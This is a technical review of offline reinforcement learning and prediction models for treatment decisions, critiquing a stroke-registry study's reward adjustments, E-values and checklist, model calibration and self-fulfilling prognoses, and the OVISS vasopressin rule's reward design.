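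Rhee first compared five families of algorithm on a common reward, in a larger cohort going back to 2008. Three were offline reinforcement learning methods, one was a Decision Transformer (a sequence model that predicts actions), and one imitated doctors. None showed an improvement. The later experiments used a single setting of one method, conservative Q-learning. Rhee used 14 rewards in all, and the argument depends on six of them.

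### How the estimate changed

With the standard reward, FQE estimated the learned policy's value to be 0.0069 higher than the doctors' (p = 0.048). Rhee then added a penalty to the reward for cases where a patient's stroke worsened markedly within 72 hours, and the advantage rose to 0.0101 (p = 0.0002).

Next, a separate model predicted each patient's mRS from 743 features. Rhee subtracted the prediction from the recorded score, making the final reward positive only for patients who did better than predicted. After Rhee adjusted the deterioration penalty in the same way, the advantage was 0.0025 (p = 0.291).

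| Final reward | No deterioration penalty | With the penalty | Penalty minus its predicted value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Based on recorded mRS | +0.0069 | +0.0101 | Not reported |
| Based on recorded minus predicted mRS | +0.0033 | −0.0065 | +0.0025 |

All of these numbers are small. One mRS point, the study's threshold for a clinically important difference, is worth 0.167 on this scale, so an advantage of 0.0101 is about 0.06 of a point. The intervals also overlap, running from +0.0001 to +0.0140 with the standard reward and from −0.0024 to +0.0075 with full adjustment. The adjusted result is therefore compatible with both no benefit and the benefit first reported.

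The two-by-two experiment was meant to show which part of the reward mattered. Subtracting predicted mRS lowered the estimate by 0.0036 without the deterioration penalty and by 0.0167 with it. The average of these changes, about −0.0101, is the main effect Rhee reports (p = 0.001), and the difference between them is the interaction (p = 0.004). These figures fit the first two columns of the table. The paper describes a different design, in which the second factor is whether the penalty was adjusted, but that design would need the missing cell.

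Rhee also says that the final reward accounts for 218.6% of the fall from +0.0101 to +0.0025. The percentage is above 100 because adjusting the final reward alone lowered the estimate to −0.0065, significantly worse than the doctors, and adjusting the penalty as well raised it to +0.0025. If each adjustment only removed more of a false benefit, the estimate should not have fallen below zero and then risen.

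A second experiment used one-year outcomes for 35,744 patients. The advantage was 0.0133 (p = 0.001) with recorded outcomes and −0.0004 (p = 0.843) after the subtraction, so the pattern is not specific to the three-month score. The experiment is not an independent replication, because the patients come from the same registry and nearly all of them were in the first experiment.

### Why the subtraction should cancel out

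Call the prediction $\hat f(x_0)$, where $x_0$ is what doctors know about the patient at the start. Subtracting it from the recorded mRS changes the value of any policy $\pi$ as follows:

$$V_{\text{adjusted}}(\pi)=V_{\text{recorded}}(\pi)+\frac{\gamma}{6}\,\mathbb E\bigl[\hat f(x_0)\bigr]$$

The last term is an average over patients as they arrive, before any policy has acted, so it is the same for the learned policy and for the doctors. It cancels when one value is subtracted from the other.

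Suppose half the patients have a predicted mRS of 1 and half have a predicted mRS of 4, and they score exactly that under the doctors' treatment. A policy that lowers the second group's score to 3.9 improves the average from 2.5 to 2.45, an advantage of $0.05/6$, or 0.0083. If scores are instead measured against the predictions, the doctors' average is 0 and the policy's is 0.05 of a point better, so the advantage is still 0.0083.

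The same argument applies to a biased estimate. If information missing from the state biases FQE's estimate of a treatment's effect, the bias is the same before and after the subtraction, as long as the prediction uses only information in the state. With enough data and a flexible enough regression, the subtraction should not change the estimated advantage of a fixed policy. In this study the estimate did change, so at least one of those conditions failed.

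The adjusted three-month reward also drops the extra penalty for death and the bonus for a good recovery. Both depend on what happens after treatment, so removing them can change the true difference between two policies. No reported result uses recorded mRS without the penalty and bonus. The one-year comparison is cleaner because its unadjusted final reward is just the recorded score minus the cohort average.

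The fall from +0.0069 to +0.0033 is a difference between two policies as well as two rewards, because Rhee trained a policy on each reward and then evaluated it with that reward. The effective sample size (ESS) was 0.21% of the cohort for the policy trained on the standard reward and 2.5% for the policy trained on the adjusted one. The ESS formula does not include the reward, so this twelvefold difference suggests that the two policies recommended noticeably different treatments, unless the model of doctors' behaviour also changed.

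**The prediction used more information than the policy had.** The prognosis model had 743 features and the policy's state had 421. The state left out the cause of the stroke, for example, which the model included and which influences the drugs doctors choose. Subtracting the model's predictions can therefore remove real confounding. In the earlier example, doctors gave a useless drug mostly to sicker patients. If the registry recorded severity but the state left it out, a prognosis model would predict the 34 deaths among treated patients and the 16 among untreated ones, and subtracting its predictions would remove the whole false difference. But this is ordinary confounding, which adding severity to the state would also fix.

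A covariate-balance check could test for this. It weights each patient by the inverse of the estimated probability of their treatment, then compares the average characteristics of patients on different treatments. Spear, Pope and Sebire (2026), in *Evaluating covariate balance for long time horizon Markov decision processes*, applied such a check to sepsis records with up to 18 steps. They could not tell whether the imbalance they found came from bias or from noise in the check. With two steps the check should be less noisy, at least for the common treatments. Running it on the registry variables that the stroke policy did not use would show whether doctors had acted on them.

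The prognosis model's extra features may also include some that treatment could already have affected. The state leaves out disability at discharge, stroke severity at discharge and length of stay for that reason. An appendix lists these exclusions for the state but not for the prognosis model, and the feature counts suggest that the model kept them. The registry supplied 749 features, and removing six treatment indicators leaves exactly the 743 that the model uses. If so, a drug that reduced disability by discharge would also improve the patient's predicted outcome, and subtracting that prediction would remove part of a real benefit. However, the paper describes the 749 features as available at admission, which is hard to reconcile with a list of exclusions that includes discharge measurements.

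**The regressions may have been wrong.** FQE has to learn a very large effect of severity and a tiny effect of treatment from the same outcomes. The prognosis model explains 70% of the variation in mRS, so subtracting its predictions makes the regression much easier. An imperfect regression could therefore produce different value estimates before and after the subtraction, even for the same policy.

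A separate analysis of statins supports this possibility. It fits one outcome model to the 40,571 patients who went home on a statin and another to the 4,403 who did not, then averages the difference between their predictions. The analysis has no policy to retrain, and its models use 719 of the prognosis model's 743 features, so the subtraction should change very little. But the estimated benefit fell by 75%, from 0.0355 to 0.0088. The two models had probably not fully adjusted for severity, even though it was in their data. If FQE failed in the same way, severity did contaminate the result, and "confounding" is a fair word for it. But the regression would be at fault, and the explanation would not require severity to have a separate effect through the reward.

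The statin figures are uncertain. The 0.0355 above is equivalent to 0.21 mRS points, but another appendix gives an average benefit of 0.006 points for what appears to be the same unadjusted analysis.

The appendices do not show which explanation is right. The most direct test, which Rhee does not report, would be to run FQE with both rewards on the same trained policy, without retraining it. A change in the advantage would suggest that FQE or the extra features in the prognosis model were responsible, and no change would suggest that retraining was.

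### An E-value of 18.37

The result with the deterioration penalty had also passed a common check for unmeasured confounding. The *E-value* is the minimum strength of association that an unmeasured confounder would need with both treatment and outcome to explain a result away. For a risk ratio $RR$ above 1, the formula is

$$E=RR+\sqrt{RR\,(RR-1)}$$

If an outcome is twice as common with treatment as without, $E$ is $2+\sqrt2$, or about 3.4. A confounder whose risk ratios with treatment and with outcome were both below 3.4 could not explain the whole association. *Methodological Tutorial Series for Epidemiological Studies* explains that this threshold is conditional on the covariates already measured.

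The advantage of 0.0101 had an E-value of 18.37, which would normally suggest a very robust result. Rhee argues that it gave no protection because E-values address confounders outside the data, while this bias came in through the reward. Rhee is partly right about scope, since an E-value cannot detect a badly fitted regression or a reward that measures the wrong thing. But if the bias came from registry variables missing from the policy's state, FQE had not adjusted for them, and a correctly calculated E-value would cover them like any other omitted confounder.

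A more basic fault is that the calculation measures how consistent the runs were, when an E-value should depend on how large the effect is. A difference in policy value is not a risk ratio, so Rhee converted it with $RR=\exp(|\Delta V|/\mathrm{SE})$, where $\Delta V$ is the advantage and $\mathrm{SE}$ is a standard error from repeated runs. The main analysis repeated five-fold cross-validation with three random seeds. For the same advantage of 0.0101, the E-value is 18.37 when the results are treated as three independent units, 35.79 with five, and 302.43 with fifteen.

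The usual formula for converting an effect on a continuous outcome to a risk ratio is $RR\approx\exp(0.91d)$, where $d$ is the effect divided by the outcome's standard deviation. *Stable Marital Histories Predict Happiness and Health Across Educational Groups*, a study from another field, uses it and credits it to VanderWeele and Ding, who introduced the E-value. The standard deviation of mRS in the stroke cohort was 1.7 points, so an advantage of 0.0101, or 0.06 points, gives $d\approx0.036$ and a risk ratio of 1.03. The E-value is about 1.2, which means a weak confounder would be enough to explain the advantage.

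Rhee acknowledges that the conversion is non-standard and argues that lower E-values would make the unadjusted results even less robust. That is true, but it also weakens the lesson about E-values, because E-values from the usual conversion would have given reason to doubt the result from the start.

*Developing best-practice guidelines for the reporting of E-values* recommends reporting an E-value for the confidence interval too, naming likely confounders, and comparing the E-values with the strength of known covariates. Here the lower confidence limit, +0.0058, would give an E-value of about 1.16.

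### Learned values, FQE and the 2021 ranking study

WIS could not serve as a cross-check because its ESS was 0.21%, or about 94 of 44,894 patients, and its largest weight was close to $10^{15}$. The weights were so uneven mainly because the policy recommended an anticoagulant alone far more often than doctors did for patients with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that can cause clots. A doubly robust estimate with its weights capped at 10 differed from FQE by 0.055, eight times the advantage it was supposed to confirm. With the adjusted reward, the difference was 0.007, which is within the study's tolerance of 0.02, but that tolerance is larger than any advantage estimated with FQE.

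Rhee also compared FQE with the values the algorithms had learned during training. Over about 450 training runs, the learned values gave estimates 5 to 131 times larger than FQE's.

Learned values tend to be too high because training repeatedly picks the action with the highest estimate, which may be highest partly by luck. Suppose six treatments are equally good, and their estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 0.05. The highest estimate will be about 0.063 too high on average, more than six times the largest three-month advantage in the stroke study. Training then uses this inflated estimate as a target for earlier decisions. FQE evaluates a fixed policy without picking a maximum at each round, so it avoids this source of error, though it has others. The 5-to-131 range is a ratio to FQE's estimates, not to the true values, and a ratio can be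 very large just because FQE's estimate is close to zero.

Rhee presents this result as confirmation of Tang and Wiens, whose 2021 study of a simulated sepsis task did much to establish FQE in medical work. In that study, FQE ranked 96 policies well and learned values ranked them badly. But Tang and Wiens wanted to choose a good policy from a set of candidates, so they reported ranking and *regret* (the value lost by choosing the top-scoring policy when another was better), but not the size of the errors. A method that overestimates every policy equally has no regret. They also kept predicted values within the possible range of −1 to +1 while fitting, which limited how far the values could be inflated.

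FQE and WIS had the lowest regret in that simulation. The weighted doubly robust estimator's regret sometimes exceeded 0.5 on the two-point scale. All the methods did much better when they could pick a shortlist, because their top five usually included the best policy or one almost as good. Tang and Wiens therefore suggested using WIS, which takes little compute, to reduce the number of candidates before applying the slower FQE. Cutting 96 candidates to 24 with WIS gave results as good as FQE alone, or better. Regret rose somewhat when the validation data came from near-optimal treatment instead of random treatment, because the records contained fewer alternatives.

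These findings give only limited support to FQE in the stroke study. The simulated patients had five variables, with no missing values or measurement noise, and the policies ranged from very poor to good. The stroke result depends on a difference of about 0.01 on a scale from roughly −1.3 to +0.1. A method can rank widely spaced policies correctly and still fail to detect a gap that small.

### One registry and almost one decision

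The stroke problem is barely sequential. Between the acute phase and discharge, 414 of the 421 features (98.3%) stayed almost the same. Six of the other seven record which drugs the patient was taking, and the seventh is the 24-hour severity score, which most records lack. For 73.4% of patients, the policy preferred the same treatment at both steps. A two-step problem is therefore little help in studying how FQE's errors can build up over a long course of treatment, as in sepsis.

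All the patients came from specialist Korean hospitals that followed guidelines closely, which left a learned policy little room to improve on practice. The analysis also leaves out about 4,900 patients with no three-month score, whose strokes were more severe on average (6.8 on the admission severity scale, compared with 4.0 for those included). The outcome measure is also a problem, because these drugs mainly prevent a second stroke, and disability at three months reflects the first stroke much more than it reflects that prevention.

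Rhee checked in two ways whether the subtraction might remove real treatment effects. One calculation showed that the loss could be up to 27%, and when Rhee added artificial effects to simulated outcomes, the method recovered 74% to 77% of them. Correcting for a 27% loss would raise the adjusted estimate only from 0.0033 to about 0.0045. But both checks cover only statins, and the policy also chooses antiplatelet drugs and anticoagulants. Rhee also added the artificial effects directly to the final score without changing the discharge measurements, so the second check could not detect a loss through those measurements.

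### The six-step checklist

From this experience Rhee drew up a checklist for offline reinforcement learning in medicine.

| Step | Check | Result in the stroke study |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Report FQE, and do not interpret learned values alone if they are at least twice as large | Learned values were 5 to 131 times larger |
| 2 | Require an ESS of at least 10% of the cohort | 0.21% |
| 3 | Calculate an E-value for unmeasured confounding | 18.37 for the advantage of 0.0101 |
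| 4 | Subtract predicted prognosis from the reward and evaluate again | The advantage was no longer significant |
| 5 | Compare with methods outside reinforcement learning | The estimated statin benefit fell by 75% to 90%; no drug comparison showed a significant reduction in repeat ischaemic strokes |
| 6 | Test whether findings in subgroups are stable | A difference by stroke severity remained; one between hospitals disappeared |

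Rhee applied the list to three widely cited papers: the AI Clinician study, a later sepsis policy and a policy for coronary artery disease. Two had relied on WIS and one on matching patients. None had reported FQE, so the finding about inflated learned values does not apply to their results.

The checklist comes from a single registry, and Rhee leaves external validation to future work. Before others adopt the checklist, step 3 should use a conversion based on effect size, and step 4 should score the same trained policy with both rewards, using a prognosis model that excludes anything measured after treatment began.

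## Calibrated models that mislead about treatment

Rhee's checklist has no calibration check, although calibration is a standard test of clinical prediction models. Researchers can check the calibration of three quantities that matter to a treatment policy: the estimated probability that clinicians choose each treatment, the predicted outcome or policy value, and the predicted risk once doctors have begun to act on a model. Any of these can be well calibrated while the policy withholds a treatment that works.

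### The probability that clinicians choose a treatment

Errors in the estimated probabilities of clinicians' choices multiply over a course of treatment. Overstating each probability by 10% makes the weight for a 20-step course too small by a factor of about 6.7.

Weighted importance sampling (WIS) cancels an error in the weights if it is the same for every patient, but errors that compound at each step grow with the length of the course. If a model overstates the probability of the clinician's action by 10% at every step, a five-step weight shrinks by a factor of 1.6 and a 20-step weight by a factor of 6.7. The patient with the five-step course then counts about 4.2 times too much relative to the one with the 20-step course.

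Raghu, Gottesman and colleagues published an early study of this problem, *Behaviour Policy Estimation in Off-Policy Policy Evaluation* (2018). They began with a simulated task, moving around a map for 15 steps, where they knew the true action probabilities. An average error of only 0.06 in the estimated probabilities could shift the WIS estimate by more than 50%.

They then fitted four models of how doctors chose among the 25 dose combinations for sepsis. For 500 held-out patient states, they compared each model's probabilities with the doses doctors gave in the most similar held-out states. The table shows the average total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities. It runs from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). Higher SOFA scores mean worse organ failure.

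| Model of doctors' choices | SOFA 0–4 | SOFA 5–9 | SOFA 10–13 | SOFA 14–23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours | 0.129 | 0.152 | 0.210 | 0.199 |
| Random forest | 0.214 | 0.254 | 0.309 | 0.337 |
| Logistic regression | 0.249 | 0.269 | 0.309 | 0.356 |
| Neural network | 0.213 | 0.246 | 0.399 | 0.426 |

The neural network's error was twice as large for the most severely ill patients as for the least ill. An average over all patients would hide this difference, and WIS would not cancel it. The nearest-neighbour model looks best, but the comparison favours it because the reference probabilities also come from nearest neighbours.

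Raghu and colleagues also ran a test without this circularity. They divided the patients into two groups and used one group's records to estimate the average return under the other group's treatment, which they could check against the recorded returns. With a random division, the mean squared error of WIS was 2.48 using nearest neighbours and 4.04 using the neural network. When one group contained only patients who had never received vasopressors, the errors were 2.04 and 4.65. That comparison is harder to interpret, because untreated patients tend to be healthier and the groups' returns would differ even under the same treatment. With a doubly robust estimator, the choice between the two models made almost no difference.

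However, Hanna, Niekum and Stone (2018) found in *Importance Sampling Policy Evaluation with an Estimated Behavior Policy* that probabilities estimated from the same data often gave more accurate results than the true ones. Suppose doctors treat with probability 0.5 but happen to treat seven of ten similar patients. Ordinary importance sampling with the true probability would put the value of always treating 40% above the treated patients' average return. Using the observed frequency of 0.7 removes that error.

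Some newer estimators avoid the long product by weighting each state-action pair by how often the new policy would reach it, relative to how often it appears in the records. *Bellman Calibration for Marginalized Importance Weighting in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (van der Laan and Kallus, 2026) calibrates these weights by adjusting their size while preserving their order. The weights can still be unstable where the records contain few relevant cases.

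A calibration check on the behaviour policy can therefore reveal bad weights, especially if researchers report it by severity, but not a reason for treatment that nobody recorded. In the earlier example of a useless drug given mostly to sicker patients, the estimated probability of treatment was exactly right, so a calibration check would have found no error.

### Predicted outcomes and policy values

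Let $p_a(x)$ be the probability that a patient with recorded features $x$ dies if given treatment $a$. Even if nothing unrecorded affects both treatment and death, a mortality model fitted to past records learns an average over the treatments doctors chose, whereas the risk under a new policy is a different average:

$$p_{\text{past}}(x)=\sum_a\pi_b(a\mid x)\,p_a(x),\qquad p_{\text{new}}(x)=\sum_a\pi_e(a\mid x)\,p_a(x)$$

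Data from held-out patients can confirm the average on the left, but many combinations of $p_a(x)$ produce that average, and they can imply quite different risks under the new policy.

A pneumonia model developed to identify patients who could safely stay at home predicted a low risk of death for people with asthma. In *The risks of risk assessment*, van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues (2024) explain that these patients had done well because hospitals treated them intensively. The prediction was correct under past care, but sending the patients home would have removed the treatment that kept their risk low.

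Adding treatment to the model's inputs does not solve the problem. Van Geloven and colleagues entered the details of a woman who smokes and takes blood pressure medication into PREDICT, a cardiovascular model from New Zealand. Her predicted five-year risk was 11%, and it fell to 8% when they changed only the medication entry to "no". This is probably because the medication identifies people with a history of high blood pressure, which the model did not include. Restricting the data to treated patients does not help either. Van Geloven and colleagues cite a review of 58 prognostic studies of ECMO, in which a machine oxygenates the blood outside the body. All 58 included only patients who received ECMO, yet 11 aimed to help doctors decide whether to start it.

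*2-Step Agent* (2026) gives an example in which a perfectly calibrated model does not reveal whether a treatment helps or harms. An outcome, for which higher is better, depends on a patient feature $x$ and on a treatment level measured from some reference point. In one version, the past average level was 1 and each unit raised the outcome by one point. In the other, the past average was −1 and each unit lowered the outcome by one point. Past treatment therefore added one point on average in both versions, so the prediction $x+1$ is perfectly calibrated in both. Records of how much treatment each patient received could distinguish the two versions, but the model does not use treatment as an input.

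For a policy's value, calibration needs a different definition, because nobody has observed the returns the policy would produce. van der Laan and Kallus (2025), in *Bellman Calibration for V-Learning in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, call a value function $v$ calibrated if

$$v(S)=\mathbb E_\pi\bigl[R+\gamma v(S')\mid v(S)\bigr]$$

where $R$ is the next reward and $S'$ the next state. Among states with the same predicted value, the next reward plus the discounted next prediction should match that value on average under the new policy. Checking this requires a model of clinicians' choices, a model of what follows each action, or a doubly robust combination of the two. The weights cover a single step, so they vary much less than whole-course weights.

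Such a check can find values that are systematically too high or too low, but a calibrated model can still miss differences between patients. Suppose treatment lasts one step and a policy's true value is 80 for half the patients and 20 for the rest. A model that predicts 50 for everyone is calibrated, even though it gives both groups the same value. For this reason, van der Laan and Kallus describe calibration as a minimal requirement. Their bound on the error in the values adds the calibration error to the error that remains after the best possible rescaling of the predictions, then multiplies the sum by at least $1/(1-\gamma)$. With the AI Clinician's discount factor of 0.99, the multiplier is at least 100, so a small calibration error does not guarantee a small error in value. Researchers can compare estimates from fitted Q-evaluation (FQE) with the returns a policy earns in a simulator,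 but they cannot do this with hospital records.

### A cancer model whose predictions come true

A risk model combined with a treatment threshold is a simple treatment policy. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) examines what happens to the model's accuracy once doctors follow that policy.

In one hypothetical example, a medical centre has given palliative radiotherapy to all its patients with end-stage cancer. The treatment has side effects, so the centre decides to reserve it for those likely to live longest. A model trained on the centre's records predicts six-month survival from the tumour's growth rate. Patients with fast-growing tumours have a worse prognosis, so they lose access to radiotherapy. However, fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so withholding it causes more of these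 patients to die within six months, as the model predicted.

For example, suppose a centre has 500 patients with slow-growing tumours and 500 with fast-growing ones. In the slow group, 60% survive six months with or without radiotherapy. In the fast group, 40% survive with radiotherapy and 20% without it. The model learned from data collected when everyone received radiotherapy, so it predicts 60% survival for the slow group and 40% for the fast group. The centre treats anyone whose predicted survival is above 50%.

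The table also gives the AUC, the usual measure of *discrimination*, which is how well a model separates patients with different outcomes. Here, the AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen survivor had a higher predicted chance of survival than a randomly chosen patient who died, with ties counting as half.

| | Treat everyone (past) | Treat slow-growing only (model's policy) | Treat fast-growing only |
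|---|---|---|---|
| Survivors, slow-growing | 300 of 500 | 300 of 500 | 300 of 500 |
| Survivors, fast-growing | 200 of 500 | 100 of 500 | 200 of 500 |
| Overall survival | 50% | 40% | 50% |
| AUC | 0.60 | 0.71 | 0.60 |
| Original predictions | Calibrated | 40% predicted, 20% observed in the fast group | Calibrated |

With only two possible predictions, the AUC is the average of sensitivity and specificity. Under the model's policy, 300 of the 400 survivors had the higher prediction and 400 of the 600 patients who died had the lower one, which gives an AUC of $(0.75+0.667)/2=0.71$. The model's discrimination improves even though the policy causes 100 extra deaths.

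Real prognostic tools have similar uses. The Manchester score for small-cell lung cancer, mentioned by van Amsterdam and colleagues, is meant to spare patients with a poor outlook from overtreatment. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes a hypothetical rule that denies ECMO to patients whose predicted chance of survival is below 10%. Recipients of stem-cell transplants might fall below that threshold and then do even worse without ECMO. If ECMO later improved enough to help them, the hospital would have no data from treated recipients to reveal the benefit.

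### What the AUC result proves

The formal result applies to one binary treatment, one binary outcome and one binary feature that divides patients into two groups. Before deployment, either everyone received the treatment or nobody did. Afterwards, doctors treat everyone in the group whose predicted probability of the outcome is above the threshold and nobody in the other. The proportion of patients in each group stays the same, and both outcomes occur in each group before and after deployment.

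Under these assumptions, van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that the AUC stays the same or rises if the treatment does not reduce the probability of the predicted outcome in either group. If it reduces that probability in both groups, the AUC falls. Deployment harms a group if it withdraws a treatment that helps them or introduces one that hurts them. A model can therefore harm a group without its AUC falling, as the cancer model does. The proof does not use the model's AUC on historical data, so even an excellent external validation does not rule out this harm.

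Treatment changes for only one of the groups, and the AUC rises when this widens the gap between the groups' outcomes. Whether the wider gap is good depends on who was treated before. If nobody had received radiotherapy, offering it to the group with the better prognosis could also widen the gap, but by improving that group's outcomes.

The reverse mistake is possible too. Suppose a model correctly predicts heart attack risks of 10% and 30% for two groups of 500, and doctors respond by giving the second group a drug that halves its risk. The drug prevents 75 heart attacks, but the AUC drops from 0.66 to 0.56. A hospital that judged the model by its AUC might withdraw it.

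Numerical experiments by van Amsterdam and colleagues suggest that a model can cause harm while its discrimination improves, even when treatment effects are not extreme. This happened with treatment odds ratios between 0.4 and 2.5 (the range given in the 2023 preprint), and the AUC sometimes rose by more than 0.1. The researchers chose these settings, so the results do not show how often the problem occurs in hospitals. The theorem also does not apply directly to sepsis, where doctors already vary treatment from patient to patient.

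### Calibration before and after deployment

In the cancer example, a calibration check would have revealed the harm that the AUC did not show, since the model predicted that 40% of the fast group would survive and 20% did. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove a more general result. Suppose a model is calibrated on historical data and its policy treats one group but not the other. The model remains calibrated after deployment if and only if, in each group, either the treatment stayed the same or it has no effect on the outcome.

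The proof assumes that the two groups have different predictions. When several kinds of patient share a prediction, the policy could help some and harm others by the same amount, leaving calibration intact. Even then, if a model is calibrated both before and after deployment and the mix of patients is unchanged, the overall outcome rate cannot have changed, because it equals the average prediction both times.

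van Amsterdam and colleagues conclude that a model calibrated at both times is not useful for treatment decisions. That is too strong when a treatment has costs besides the predicted outcome. In the last column of the table, the centre withholds radiotherapy from the 500 patients it does not help. Survival and calibration stay exactly as they were, and 500 people avoid the side effects, which was the reason for changing the policy.

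Retraining the model can remove the warning. If the centre retrains it on patients treated under the new policy, the model will predict 60% and 20%. It will then be perfectly calibrated with an AUC of 0.71, and the centre will still withhold radiotherapy from the fast group. No one in that group now receives radiotherapy, so the new records contain no evidence that it would help them. A learned policy retrained on records that it has shaped could lose support in the data for alternative treatments in the same way.

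### Faulty probabilities and drift

Calibration checks remain useful for finding inaccurate probabilities, such as one sepsis model's estimates of discharge. They can also detect drift, when the patients or their care change. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025) cites a study of seven models for acute kidney injury over nine years. The models' discrimination stayed stable while their calibration deteriorated, so a hospital that tracked only the AUC would have missed the change.

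There is also a mathematical argument that calibration protects patients. *Why decision curves go above or below treat-all and treat-none* (2026) reviews a proof that if observed frequencies match every predicted risk, treating above a threshold does at least as well on average as treating everyone or no one. Particular subgroups may still do worse. "Well" here means *net benefit*, which at a threshold $t$ is

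$$\mathrm{NB}=\frac{\text{treated, with outcome}}{n}-\frac{t}{1-t}\cdot\frac{\text{treated, without outcome}}{n}$$

where $n$ is the number of patients. This formula credits each treated patient who has the predicted outcome, regardless of whether treatment changed it. On the centre's historical data with $t=0.5$, treating only the slow group has a net benefit of $0.3-0.2=0.1$, while treating everyone scores zero. Net benefit therefore favours the policy that causes 100 extra deaths. The guarantee is relevant to patients only if the predicted outcome is a good guide to who gains from treatment.

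A fall in calibration after deployment can have more than one cause. In the heart attack example, the second group has a predicted risk of 30% and an observed risk of 15% because the drug works, but a change in the population could produce the same gap. Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2022), in *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms*, show that ignoring such treatment can cause false alarms. They developed a monitoring procedure that accounts for it, and used it to check whether a risk calculator for nausea and vomiting after surgery lost calibration during the COVID-19 pandemic. *Designing monitoring strategies for deployed machine learning algorithms* (2023) also warns that the usual accuracy measures are biased unless they account for patients' probability of treatment. But if every high-risk patient receives the drug, no adjustment can recover their untreated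 risk from those records.

### Predicting outcomes under a specified treatment

The alternative is to predict a patient's risk under a named treatment strategy, such as never starting a drug, or starting it now and continuing. This risk is the probability, given what is known at the start, that an event occurs by a certain time if the patient follows the strategy. *Prediction Under Interventions* (Keogh and Van Geloven, 2024) introduces a way to test the calibration of such predictions on observational records.

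Their method follows each patient in the validation data only until treatment departs from the strategy. Patients who remain then receive more weight if people like them usually departed. For a strategy with treatment $a_k$ at visit $k$, the weight at time $t$ is

$$w(t)=\prod_{k\le t}\frac{1}{\Pr(A_k=a_k\mid\text{strategy followed so far, recorded history})}$$

where $A_k$ is the treatment given. The last step groups patients by predicted risk, for example into tenths, and compares the average prediction in each group with the weighted proportion who had the event.

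Suppose a model predicts a 26% risk of death without treatment for 100 patients, of whom 60 have mild illness and 40 have severe illness. Doctors leave 50 of the mild patients and 10 of the severe patients untreated, and five of the untreated patients in each group die. The death rate among untreated patients is 10 out of 60, or 17%, so the model seems to overestimate the risk. But to reflect the full group of 100, each untreated mild patient should count as $60/50=1.2$ patients and each untreated severe patient as $40/10=4$. The weighted death rate is $(1.2\times5+4\times5)/100$, or 26%, which matches the prediction.

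The method makes four assumptions. Two are also conditions of off-policy evaluation: no unmeasured confounding, here called *exchangeability*, and support, here called *positivity*. The third, *consistency*, is that someone who happened to follow the strategy had the same outcome they would have had if it had been assigned to them. The fourth is that the model that supplies the weights is correct.

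The formula is the importance weight for a policy that always follows the strategy, so it has the same difficulties with long courses of treatment. Keogh and Van Geloven report that none of 13 studies in a recent review of such models had assessed the models' predictive performance. Their method makes this assessment possible, but *Making predictions under interventions* notes that such models rest on assumptions that observed data cannot verify.

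A randomised trial removes confounding of the treatments it assigns, but van Geloven and colleagues caution that trials are often too small and selective to support individual predictions. To test whether a prediction model helps patients once doctors use it, van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend giving it to randomly chosen caregivers and comparing their patients' outcomes with those of patients whose caregivers do not have it.

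## A vasopressin rule tested on records from other hospitals

Before a trial is possible, researchers can at least test a learned policy on records from hospitals whose data were not used to train it. A prominent recent example of this external validation is OVISS (Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock). The study trained a policy for when to start vasopressin as a second drug in patients with septic shock, which is sepsis with dangerously low blood pressure.

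Doctors usually begin with norepinephrine. If blood pressure stays too low, they may add vasopressin, a hormone that narrows the blood vessels by a different route. Nobody knows the best time to add it. International guidelines from 2021 weakly suggest doing so when the norepinephrine dose reaches 0.25 to 0.5 micrograms per kilogram per minute (µg/kg/min). That range comes from expert practice rather than randomised trials, as Zhang, Han and colleagues (2026) point out in *Severity-stratified vasopressor-escalation strategies in septic shock*.

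### One decision an hour

In *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock*, Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) derived their rule from 3,608 patients at five California hospitals. They held back another 628 patients from the same hospitals, then applied the finished rule to 10,217 patients from 227 other American hospitals. All the patients were already receiving norepinephrine.

The state combined baseline characteristics, such as age and other illnesses, with 14 features updated every hour. These included the time since shock began, the norepinephrine dose, blood pressure, the SOFA score for organ failure, and lactate, which tends to rise when the circulation is failing. Each hour the rule could start vasopressin or continue without it. It did not set a dose or determine when to stop it. Records ended when the patient recovered from shock or left intensive care, or after 120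 hours.

The rule differed from clinicians much more in how many patients it would treat with vasopressin than in when it would start the drug. It recommended vasopressin for 87% of the external patients, while clinicians gave it to 31%. It would have started the drug at a median of 4 hours after the onset of shock instead of 5, and at a median norepinephrine dose of 0.20 µg/kg/min instead of 0.37.

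| External source | Hospitals | Patients | Given vasopressin: clinicians / rule | Median hours to start: clinicians / rule | Median norepinephrine dose at start: clinicians / rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-IV (Boston) | 1 | 3,056 | 49% / 87% | 4 / 5 | 0.28 / 0.16 |
| eICU-CRD (across the US) | 208 | 910 | 20% / 89% | 6 / 3 | 0.68 / 0.35 |
| UPMC (Pennsylvania) | 18 | 6,251 | 24% / 87% | 6 / 4 | 0.60 / 0.20 |

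Clinicians in Boston used vasopressin about twice as often as those in the other two sources, but the rule recommended it for nearly nine in ten patients in all three. The rule had therefore not simply copied local habits, but it also did not distinguish very finely between patients who need the drug and those who don't.

### A reward that favours vasopressin

*OVISS*, a review for intensive-care doctors by Hrishee Vaidya on The Bottom Line, describes the reward, which subtracted 20 points for death and added 1 for each hour of survival. It also added points for improvement over the next few hours: 3 for a lower SOFA score and 1 each for lower lactate, less norepinephrine, and a return to normal blood pressure.

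Vaidya notes that a patient who leaves intensive care after 24 hours earns the same number of survival points as one who dies there after 44 hours, since $44-20=24$. With the study's discount factor of 0.99, the patient who dies scores slightly higher, at 22.8 points against 21.4.

The SOFA reward raises a similar problem. It is based on the change in the score over the next six hours, and the program apparently recalculates it every hour. If so, a single lasting fall in the score counts six times and earns 18 points, almost enough to offset the penalty for a death. Murray, Bauer and colleagues (2026), in *ABC’S of AI*, point out more generally that small repeated rewards can add up to more than the penalty for dying.

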